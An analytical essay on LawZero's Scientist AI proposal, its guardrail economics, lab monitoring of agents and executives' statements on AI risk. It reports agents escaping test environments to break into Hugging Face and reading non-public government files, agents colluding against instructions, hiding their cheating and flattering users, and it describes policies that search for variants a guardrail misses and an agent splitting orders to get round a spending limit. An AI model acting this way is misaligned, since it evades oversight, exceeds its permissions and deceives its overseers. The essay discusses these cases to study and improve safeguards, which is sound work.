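When LawZero released the paper, it claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument is that a Predictor would have to give consistently misleading answers to many questions to cause serious harm on purpose. Each misleading answer would depart from the probabilities that the evidence supports, and training penalises such departures. Training that makes the Predictor more accurate therefore also makes deception harder.

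Bengio and colleagues attach conditions to both halves of the claim. For accuracy, they need the following:

- The developers have separated established facts from claims that somebody made, and the data contain enough information about how the world works.
- The training objective has only one best solution, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from that data and its starting assumptions.
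- With more computation, the network gets close to those probabilities on the questions people ask after release.
- The Predictor takes statements in their intended sense, even in subjects where it has seen few established facts.

They assume the last two conditions without proving them, though they offer arguments for both. They also treat accuracy as something the system approaches with more data and computing power. A lab with a fixed budget wants to know how good the model will be when the money runs out, and the proofs don't establish that.

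For safety, nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. Nobody may have rigged the data to steer the outcome, and the ideal reasoner's own answers must be safe once the guardrail has screened them. The harm must also be of a kind that takes many coordinated errors or very large ones. Under these conditions, the paper gives an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

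If all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce were grouped by training error, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. In an invented example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny, because few random networks would happen to deceive people in a coordinated way, and that *C* is likely to be small, because training gives no signal that favours danger. Nobody has trained a frontier-scale Predictor on which to check either number.

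Even if all the conditions hold, the paper's proofs don't refute Gwern's claim that a system which chooses its own data and acts on its conclusions will beat one that does not. In the paper, accuracy means closeness to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from a fixed set of data. A lab could therefore accept every proof and still expect an agent to sell better.

The paper is more useful against the worry that Scientist AI would lose the abilities of today's language models. Bengio and colleagues argue that sorting the data into facts and claims adds information and removes none. They also show how to recover ordinary next-word prediction from the new format by asking, for each possible next word, how probable it is that the text continues with that word. So in principle, a Predictor that has learned its task well should still be able to predict text. They describe this as an engineering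 requirement and say they have not tested whether current training methods meet it.

### An agent built on the predictor

Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had put too much weight on non-agentic systems when "what the world is demanding" is agents. To meet that demand more directly, he had more recently been working on a design that turns the Predictor into an agent.

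The Predictor estimates how likely each of the agent's possible actions is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. These estimates are enough to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The same network also acts as the guardrail, with its own limit on the probability of harm.

The separate limit on the chance of an accident matters because a system that only maximised its chance of succeeding safely could choose the more dangerous option. Suppose the drug team wants a candidate by the end of the month. Testing compounds from a catalogue has a 20 per cent chance of meeting that goal and almost no chance of an accident. Making a new, reactive compound has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the goal and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If success and accidents are independent, the new compound has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding safely, against 20 per cent for the catalogue,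 so the system would choose the new compound. A limit of, say, 0.1 per cent on the chance of an accident would rule it out.

Bengio worries that the policy in such a system may exploit the Predictor's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, it will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but a policy that searches through 10,000 harmful variations will find about ten that pass. If a lab trains the policy separately and lets it learn from past rejections, the policy may become good at finding variations that pass.

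Bengio therefore proposes to train the policy and the guardrail together as a single network. The Predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the developers would keep the policy out of areas where the guardrail's answers are uncertain. He admits that no guardrail could hold against an agent trained to defeat it.

With this design, Bengio would be asking labs to train agents differently rather than give them up. In the earlier payoff example, a lab that switched would still have an agent to sell, so it would lose only through any drop in quality and any delay caused by the new method. This much smaller sacrifice is the best reason to think a lab might switch without a mandate. However, a lab selling these agents would have adopted Bengio's training method but not a non-agentic system.

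The safety case also changes, because the new agent has all three pillars of agency and its safety would depend entirely on how the lab trained it. That training might not make it safe. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Bengio would answer that the problem comes from rewarding a system for the effects of its actions, and that his agent would learn by predicting instead.

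He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics gives the agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper does not establish this, because agents built on the Predictor are outside its scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes them as a current research direction. So the agent, which is the version labs are most likely to want, has the least published support.

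It is also the most expensive version. Bengio said the agent would need roughly as much computing power as the best existing models, which is more than LawZero can afford. He thought it might take "more years than months".

### What would persuade a lab

LawZero hopes to convince companies with a smaller demonstration. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours, both meant to show that honesty improves and capability doesn't fall.

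In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. Only the training objective and the format of the data would differ, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the method. But the models would be far too small to compete commercially, and a lab could reasonably doubt that the result would hold at a much larger scale.

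In the other, LawZero would take a large existing model, preferably from before its developer applied reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it with the Scientist AI objective. Researchers would measure how often the model deceives people during fine-tuning, and they hope to see a steady decline. The resulting model would be much closer to something a company could sell, and the experiment would cost far less than training from scratch. The mathematical guarantee would no longer hold, though Bengio thinks the model would "probably" be fine.

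Capability has already proved hard to measure. Bengio said LawZero's researchers had found that a little fine-tuning on any data lowers the benchmark scores of most open-weight models. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely to the tests. He gave no figures, so this is only an informal observation, but the effect could easily make Scientist AI look worse than it is. If a model scores 70 before fine-tuning and 63 after LawZero trains it, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same length would have lowered its score to 64, the new objective accounts for only one point of the seven-point drop. LawZero could separate the two effects by giving a second copy ordinary fine-tuning and testing both copies on questions that neither could have seen.

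The 2026 paper also suggests ways to test its assumptions. Researchers could ask the Predictor the same question in several wordings and languages and check that the probabilities agree. They could also compare its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody made the claim. If the Predictor failed to distinguish the two outside mathematics and science, it would just be imitating what people write.

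The July announcement proposes two experiments but reports no results, so labs don't yet have a comparison of honesty and capability on which to base a decision. The question that matters most to their business is whether an agent built this way can finish long tasks as well as the ones they already sell, and even good results from both experiments wouldn't answer it. Someone would have to build that agent and run it on the same tasks, with the same computing budget, as an agent a lab had trained in the usual way.

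Bengio hopes that the two cheaper experiments will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a full-scale model, which would cost billions of dollars, several times what LawZero has raised. If the results are good, the easiest response for a lab would be only to fine-tune its existing agents toward honesty. That would cost little and might well help, but it would not give the lab the guarantee that distinguishes Scientist AI from the safety training labs already do.

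## The case that companies would add it as a guardrail and keep their agents

A lab could also keep its agents and pay for a guardrail that checks their actions. Supporters of this view think labs have a commercial reason to want a trustworthy one. Accidents cost money, and customers who expect them will keep agents away from payments, patient records and other sensitive work. A lab that could stop most harmful actions beforehand would pay out less and sell more. In the earlier payoff example, a guardrail that halved the chance of harm was worth adding once the lab bore more than a tenth of the damage, well below the share at which it would give up agents.

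### From a proposed action to a decision

With a guardrail in place, the agent can only propose an action, such as ordering a chemical. Ordinary, inspectable software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then has the Predictor estimate the risk of the proposal. If the estimate is above the threshold, a fallback takes over. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest passing the decision to a person or using a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits. They would also use the guardrail to look for dangerous behaviour while the lab is still training the agent.

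The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, because Bengio and colleagues think persistent memory could help hidden goals form. The scaffold therefore has to supply the background for every check. For a drug agent that has worked all night, that background could include a long record of earlier orders, and longer questions take more computation.

### When a guardrail pays for itself

A hypothetical company's agents perform 100,000 actions a month that spend money or change records. One in 10,000 of these actions is harmful and costs $50,000 on average, so the company expects to lose $500,000 a month.

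When the guardrail stops an action, an employee reviews it, and the review and delay together cost $100. If a harmful action would cost $50,000 and the employee always judges correctly, stopping an action is worthwhile when the probability of harm multiplied by $50,000 exceeds $100. The company should therefore set the threshold at 1 in 500. If a harmful action would cost $5 million, the threshold should be 1 in 50,000.

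The company can choose between two guardrails and would set either at 1 in 500. Each wrongly stops 500 harmless actions a month, which costs $50,000, and delays the rest by a few seconds, which costs another $20,000. The small guardrail catches six of the ten harmful actions and costs $5,000 in computing. The large one, which is as capable as the agent, catches eight and costs $200,000 in computing.

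| Per month | Small guardrail | Guardrail as capable as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| False alarms and delay | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Computing | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain if the company bears all the harm | $225,000 | $130,000 |
| Gain if the company bears 30% of the harm | $15,000 | −$150,000 |

Both guardrails save more than they cost if the company bears all the harm, but the small one is the better buy. The large one stops two more harmful actions for an extra $195,000, so it is better only if a harmful action costs more than $97,500 on average.

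A company that bears 30 per cent of the harm has a reason to run the small guardrail but not the large one. Its own loss from a harmful action is $15,000, so it would stop only actions with a risk above 1 in 150. But the people who bear the rest of the harm would be better off with a stricter limit.

False alarms can make either guardrail a net loss. If each one halts the agent until morning and costs $1,000, the 500 false alarms cost $500,000, more than the harm either guardrail prevents. To reduce this cost, the company could raise the threshold to 1 in 50, though that would let more harmful actions through, or it could give the agent other work while it waits.

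New sales could matter more than any of these costs. If one bank signed a contract worth $200,000 a month in profit because of the large guardrail, that contract would cover the cost of the extra computing.

The example supports buying some guardrail much more strongly than it supports buying Scientist AI. The mathematical guarantees don't change this much for everyday accidents, because they concern a Predictor that would mislead people in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A customer worried about duplicate payments would be paying for accuracy, which it can compare with that of a cheaper monitor. Protection from a deceptive guardrail is worth more as agents become more capable, but it is hard to demonstrate in a sales trial.

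### Signs of demand at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the clearest evidence of demand, because it already monitors its agents and has described the limits of doing so. According to Blockchain News, its monitor for internal agents runs on its own GPT-5.4 model, covers more than 99.9 per cent of traffic and reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported, plus others that would have gone unnoticed. That is encouraging, though employees can report only what they see.

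Reviewing an action afterward may be enough for code, because a programmer can restore an earlier version. It is less useful for a chemical order that the supplier has already shipped. A guardrail that decides before the action would therefore add protection that this system lacks.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every training and inference run that used tools. It aims to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to all workloads connected to tools. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of unintended or unauthorised actions.

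That method became less reliable with OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. Fortune (2026) attributes the problem to a new design in which the model does part of its reasoning without expressing it in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the first press report on the design had caused undue alarm.

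Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI called the decline serious, although it said Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research vice-president, told reporters that people have to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own.

Scientist AI's best chance of adoption at a lab is probably as a guardrail that judges an agent's proposed actions without having to read its reasoning. Such a guardrail could remain useful as that reasoning becomes harder to follow. But the remedies OpenAI named were extending chain-of-thought monitoring and adding methods such as activation monitoring, which looks at signals inside the network. OpenAI can develop both in-house.

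OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also shows a company adding safeguards so that it can sell a more capable system. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework, and OpenAI says it significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Companies tend to present their safeguards favourably on launch day, but OpenAI's admission that its flagship product is harder to monitor is more credible because it doesn't obviously help sales. All of this evidence shows that one lab wants better monitoring, but not that it wants to buy a predictor from someone else.

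### Why a lab might build its own

A guardrail that has to be as capable as the agent it checks needs training at frontier scale, and Bengio hopes the labs will help pay for it, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Even with that money, LawZero would need to put the guardrail through another expensive round of training whenever a lab released a much better agent.

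A lab avoids this problem by building the monitor from its own models. Once it has trained a frontier agent, it also has an equally capable model to use as a monitor, and pays only to run it. It can adjust the monitor whenever the agent changes and doesn't have to send customers' records to an outside organisation.

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued that existing monitors are too weak and that powerful agents will eventually overwhelm them. He said that a lab's best agent, if used as the monitor, might also try to deceive people, and compared this to employing a dishonest prison guard. He proposed instead a monitor that only predicts consequences and has no goals that deception could serve.

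If that reply is right, the labs' cheapest option becomes less reliable as their agents improve. A lab will act on this only if it suspects its own models of deceiving it, and it would then have trouble explaining why it was selling the agents. Motivated reasoning, which Bengio and colleagues list among the causes of the race, would make the suspicion easy to dismiss.

Customers might care more than labs about who makes the monitor. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) quotes Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada. He compares AI to a bridge, which drivers trust because an engineer has approved the drawings and inspectors keep checking it. Forde says AI has no equivalent of these checks yet. An outside guardrail would be closer to them than a monitor that the lab makes for itself.

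It is hard to say how much customers would pay for this kind of guardrail. Patriquin cites a forecast by the market research firm Precedence Research that sales of AI trust, risk and security products will grow by nearly 500 per cent, to US$21 billion in 2035. That category includes much more than guardrails, and a ten-year forecast for such a new market is little better than a guess.

### LawZero's dealings with the labs

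LawZero's vice-president, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. She hopes to work with companies including Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build LawZero's method into their products. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

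Neither LawZero nor any frontier developer appears to have announced a contract, pilot or research agreement between them. A private arrangement is possible, but LawZero would have good reason to publicise one, since it is still trying to persuade funders. The closest tie on record is a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia, which LawZero (2026) announced in July. A chip supplier's donation is weak evidence of what the companies that train the models will buy.

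Frontier developers work with outside safety organisations. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran a pilot in which it assessed the danger of losing control of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR. The pilot required less of the labs than a guardrail would, because an assessor needs information and access, while a guardrail can stop a paying customer's work. METR also had a service to offer, whereas LawZero has no finished guardrail, so the absence of a deal between LawZero and the labs is weak evidence that they would refuse one.

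A guardrail for Claude or Gemini might not need the lab's agreement. A hospital that runs an agent on its own systems controls the software that carries out the agent's requests, so it can put a check there. Be Giant describes the aim as returning control to the people who use and deploy AI, which fits this route. However, the hospital, not the lab, would then be adopting Scientist AI, and the lab would go on selling the same agent. An outside check would be harder to add to an agent that runs entirely on the lab's computers.

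Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that the staff would still be opening champagne if everyone else's models became so safe that LawZero's product was only 10 per cent better and nobody bought it. By that standard, it would be a success if a lab copied LawZero's method and never signed a contract.

### Whether guardrails would spread agents faster

If guardrails make agents safer and more profitable, companies will probably use more agents and give them more sensitive work. Patriquin cites a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which concluded that investment in AI trust and security could pay for itself by reassuring people and encouraging adoption. That finding gives labs a reason to buy guardrails, but it also supports the objection that selling them would increase the use of agents.

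Bengio and colleagues answer in the 2025 paper that society may deploy powerful general agents "whether or not we believe it is prudent", in which case a guardrail would add a line of defence. This is a good answer for the agents that labs already sell, since refusing to build a guardrail would not take those agents off the market.

The answer is weaker for customers who avoid agents because they don't trust them. A bank that would have kept people in charge of payments might hand the job to an agent because a guardrail was available. The same paper lists enabling the "safe deployment" of agents among the guardrail's purposes, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to make deployment easier.

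If a guardrail stops eight in ten harmful actions, total harm falls unless companies use agents at least five times as much as before, assuming the new work is no more dangerous than the old. If each harmful action in the new work did twice as much damage, total harm would exceed its old level once the new work was more than twice the size of the old.

The calculation also depends on the guardrail working as well on later agents as on current ones. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on whether it would guarantee safety, especially if an agent hides its goals. They suspect that stronger assurance would require constraints on how developers design the agent itself, which a lab that only added a guardrail would not have accepted.

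## What company leaders say about agents and their risks

In public, the heads of the labs say roughly that developers can make agents safe enough and should build them. They argue that agents bring benefits that a system limited to answering questions cannot, and that releasing them gradually shows developers how they fail while the stakes are still low. They also argue that a careful lab does more good by staying at the front than by leaving the field to careless rivals, and that the market rewards safety because customers won't buy agents they can't trust.

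### Altman on agents at work

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his early January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*). According to VentureBeat (2025), he also wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said soon afterward that ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

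Weil's examples support the developers' case for agents well, because the user benefits by not having to do the work. A predictor could estimate which hotel a traveller would like best, but the traveller would still have to book the room. The case is weaker for the cures for disease that Hassabis expects from AGI. A predictor could help with much of the reasoning in the drug search, and the laboratory tests would take the same time with a predictor or an agent.

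A year later, Newport asked why Altman's forecast had not come true. The forecast was early but right about the direction, since by 2026 OpenAI was running enough agents internally to need a monitor for them. Its timing error is a reason to discount the dates executives give for the benefits of agents, but it has little bearing on whether agents are safe.

### Learning from gradual release

Altman's post also presents iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps, as key to integrating AI safely, according to a summary by the human resources association SHRM (2025). For example, a lab might first let its drug agent draft orders for a chemist to send, then let it place orders under $500, and then raise the limit. If the agent ordered a compound twice whenever a supplier was slow to confirm, the lab could find and fix the fault while each mistake cost a few hundred dollars. Even extensive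 testing beforehand might have missed it.

This works if the next version fails in roughly the same ways as the current one, people can repair the damage at each step, and the lab has time to learn between steps. That time may be short. In TED's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025), the interviewer remarked that new models seemed to arrive "pretty much every other week". The remark was casual, but at anything like that pace, a lab would release several models before it noticed a fault that takes months to appear.

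Bengio gives the most reason to doubt the condition about similar failures. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, he traces agents' misbehaviour to how developers train them. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which reflects the goals of its writers. Developers then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for right answers to problems they can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of.

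Bengio hypothesises that a system trained this way behaves as if it were searching for the actions that best achieve the rewarded goals, and that larger models trained for longer search better. He thinks better search is also more likely to lead to the tendencies he already worried about, to stay switched on and gain control. He therefore expects that misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

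If he is right, a weak agent's good behaviour is little evidence that a stronger one will behave well. A weak agent with a $500 spending limit might stop when it needs a $2,000 compound. A more capable agent with the same training might split the purchase into four orders, or get another agent to place some of them. The lab would have seen nothing wrong with the weaker agent, because it never found the loophole.

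The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A defender of gradual release can argue that the world got a serious warning and that the damage was survivable. But the agents were still in testing when they escaped, so a cautious schedule for releasing them to customers would not have protected Hugging Face. The gradual steps would have to begin much earlier, with limits on what a lab's agents can access during training and evaluation.

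### What Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the United Nations Security Council. Both had already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), published the day before. Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

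Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to ensure that each technology it releases is safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This is stronger than his promise at Davos in January, where he discussed a pause that every competitor would join. But Anthropic would judge for itself what counts as safe. The promise also concerns what the company releases, but its models, like OpenAI's, have broken into other organisations from test environments.

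He added that no one company could manage the risks alone. He asked governments to agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He also wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the industry must not accept too much risk "just because the benefits are too great and important to slow down". He wanted a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism", and said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. The press accounts don't quote him on how much risk would be too much, which is where he and Bengio would be most likely to disagree.

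The measures Altman and Amodei asked for presuppose that labs will keep building agents. Common tests would keep some agents off the market until they passed, and incident reports would show where others had failed. A lab could meet all these requirements and still sell the same kind of product. Reports of the meeting don't quote either man suggesting that labs build less agentic systems.

Their appeal got a mixed reception. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right to tell governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. The US government has the most power over American labs, so a chief executive can now say he asked for outside rules and Washington refused the international ones.

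### Bengio's complaint

At the same meeting, Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions and give the excuse that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said the companies' own choices had created the race. They had told the world they would slow down if they could, he said, and he replied, "They can." But he warned his audience not to count on them doing so.

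In his October letter to lab employees, Bengio wrote that Altman's and Amodei's speeches were very similar to his own, but complained that their conduct did not match their words. He accused the labs of deprioritizing safety research, relentlessly pursuing recursive self-improvement, and releasing agents that collude against explicit instructions. He included Hassabis among the leaders who often speak about the risk but have not done enough about it. The charge about safety research is the easiest to check in principle, but outsiders would need each lab's spending on it over several years.

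Bengio emphasizes Altman's sentence "We have a choice in front of us", and replies that the chief executives are not acting like people who believe they have one. Altman, however, was contrasting an AI like "a new renaissance" with one like a new industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He meant a choice for society as a whole, whereas Bengio means each executive's decision about the next model.

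In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a chief executive can sincerely believe that society has a choice but that his own company, acting alone, has only bad options. Bengio is right that the companies could slow down, but they are also right that going first would put them at a disadvantage. The mismatch between what leaders say and what their companies do is therefore weak evidence that the leaders were insincere, and better evidence that their speeches are a poor guide to what a lab will build next.

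Bengio also told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He thinks the danger is real, because independent experts have confirmed the agents' behaviour. But it is still reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, since a warning that a product might threaten humanity also advertises its power. A promise that could cost a company money, such as Amodei's promise to slow down, is better evidence of its intentions, provided that outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it.

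### Replies to Scientist AI itself

Company leaders' general remarks about the danger of agents, or about "doomerism", are not replies to Scientist AI. Altman, Amodei and Bengio addressed the same meeting, which gave the two executives an obvious chance to comment on the proposal, but the news reports quote neither of them on LawZero or non-agentic design. The closest thing to a response that Bengio has described is the private remark, mentioned earlier, that competition leaves the labs no attention for a different recipe. That would explain why nobody had looked closely at the proposal, but it is not a technical objection.

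If no company formally responds to the Scientist AI proposal, we could infer little from their silence. A lab that thought the idea hopeless would have no reason to write a rebuttal, and one that found it promising would have good reason to hide its interest from rivals. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a given lab is seriously interested. If interested labs would stay silent 80 per cent of the time and uninterested labs 95 per cent of the time, the lab's silence would lower that estimate only to about 17 per cent.

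Silence from a lab's leaders would be somewhat better evidence about outside pressure, because they would probably have prepared a public answer if large customers or shareholders had been asking why the lab was not pursuing a non-agentic design. A lab might also be silent because it is still testing the theory behind the current version, which has been public only since July 2026.

### "If we stop, others will not"

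The argument for having a careful lab at the frontier rests on the prediction that rivals will carry on whatever one lab does. That prediction looks sound, because customers can often find another supplier when one is too cautious for their needs. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

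Delangue thinks the biggest risk is the "asymmetry" of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he wants more open-source models. If that happens, many more people will be able to run capable agents, and restraint by a handful of labs will achieve less.

Whether a careful lab makes the world safer by staying in the race depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five labs share the market equally. Four of them each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the careful one has a 0.5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 4.4 per cent.

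If the danger comes from developing agents, the careful lab would lower the total to 3.9 per cent by leaving. If it comes from customers' use of agents, and the careful lab's customers move to the other four, leaving would raise the total to 4.9 per cent. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the first kind of danger, since the agents escaped from a test. A terrorist using a commercial agent to plan an attack would be an example of the second.

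The example leaves out influence. A leading lab might develop safety methods that others copy, and governments may listen to it more closely. Bengio grants that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change, but he adds that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Influence over governments, at least, does not seem to require selling agents. Bengio got the same hearing at the Security Council as Altman and Amodei, and none of them persuaded the White House.

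There is also reason to doubt a lab's claim to be the most careful, since every lab can make it. Suppose five labs each believe there is a 60 per cent chance that they are the most careful. Only one of them can be, so their estimates should average 20 per cent, not 60. Bengio recognises the temptation to believe what is convenient. He writes that he used to assume others would find fixes for the catastrophic risks of AI in time, because he needed to believe it to keep doing work he loved.

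The argument is more persuasive from a lab that says what would make it stop. It would name the rivals that would also have to stop, the kind of system they would all give up, and the checks it would accept as proof that they had. Amodei's request for international verification is a step in this direction. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, Altman also told the Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". If he believes that, he can't also assume that others will always refuse to stop.

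At most, the argument justifies continuing to build agents, but not without a guardrail, because a lab can check its own agents whatever its rivals do. Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model suggests that a lab can lose some business by restricting its models, although a model's refusal to discuss cyberattacks is a cruder restriction than a guardrail that assesses each action.

### Whether customers will insist on safety

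The claim that unsafe agents will not sell is convincing for ordinary accidents. Suppose a company gives an agent 12,000 tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 goes wrong, costing $500 each time. The company loses about $6,000 a year. A rival developer's agent that fails on one task in 10,000 would save the company $5,400 a year, and the company would notice the difference within months. It would pay extra for the safer agent, and developers would compete to supply it.

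Suppose each task also carries a 1 in 10 billion chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, spread evenly over a million companies. This company's use of the agent causes $120,000 a year in expected harm across all of them, but its own share is 12 cents. Even with perfect information, it would pay no more than 12 cents a year to remove the risk, so it would choose a slightly cheaper agent over a safer one. It won't have perfect information, because the chance that its own agent causes the catastrophe in a given year is about one in a million, and it could use the agent for decades without learning anything about the danger.

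| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Cost | $500 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year from this customer's use | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Part that this customer bears | $6,000 | $0.12 |

In this invented example, the catastrophe accounts for 20 times as much expected harm as ordinary accidents, yet the customer has almost no reason to care about it. The same pattern will hold for any harm that is rare and falls mostly on strangers. Hugging Face was one such stranger. The agents that attacked it came from an evaluation at OpenAI, so no decision about which agent to buy could have protected it.

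The claim could still be partly true if ordinary accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. A lab that stops its agents from ignoring a customer's spending limit may also make them less likely to ignore more important limits. Bengio's account of misbehaviour partly supports this, since he traces small and large failures to the same kind of training. If customers demanded agents that never cheat on small tasks, a developer might have to change that training, which would benefit everyone.

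But customers can only reward the behaviour they see. Bengio points out that people often rate text that tells them what they want to hear above text that is true, so users' approval helps to produce flattery. He also told the Security Council that agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating. A customer who receives a finished report with plausible figures will probably be satisfied, whether the agent did the work or faked it. An agent that hides its failures well looks more reliable than an honest one, so customers' demand for safety favours it.

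News of a near-catastrophe could change what customers want, even if they have seen no problem themselves. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read files that were not public. A government that reads such reports may hesitate to buy agents from the company involved. But this would reduce the danger only if buyers were willing to pay more for safer products, or go without, because of an attack on somebody else, and stayed willing after the news coverage ended. A lab has much better reason to expect customers to pay for fewer everyday mistakes, and an ordinary monitor can reduce those without any change to how the lab trains its agents.

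## How definitions of AGI make autonomy the goal

The leading labs describe their purpose as building AGI, or something beyond it, for everyone's benefit. A lab could replace its agents with Scientist AI and keep that mission if AGI only means a very intelligent system, but not if it means a system that works on its own.

### What the companies want to build

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A predictor that could pick the right drug candidate every time would not qualify, because chemists would still do the work.

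Adding a guardrail fits the Charter more easily. OpenAI also considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach the same outcome, so it could sell guardrails to rival builders of AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. LawZero could never trigger that promise with Scientist AI, however capable it became, because a non-agentic system does not meet the Charter's definition of AGI.

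OpenAI has not always defined AGI this way. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on an older version of its website, described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that Scientist AI could meet.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would have the interfaces of a person working remotely, including a keyboard and internet access, and could complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, like a capable employee. These properties correspond closely to Bengio's three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness), of which Scientist AI would have only intelligence.

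However, Amodei was describing what he expected AI to become. Anthropic's official purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Autonomy isn't part of that wording, so the company could switch to non-agentic systems without changing it.

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. A system that only gave advice could provide much of that help, but Meta still builds agents.

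The definition of AGI from Google DeepMind's researchers leaves the most room for a capable tool. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades performance by comparing a system with skilled adults across a wide range of mostly non-physical tasks. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

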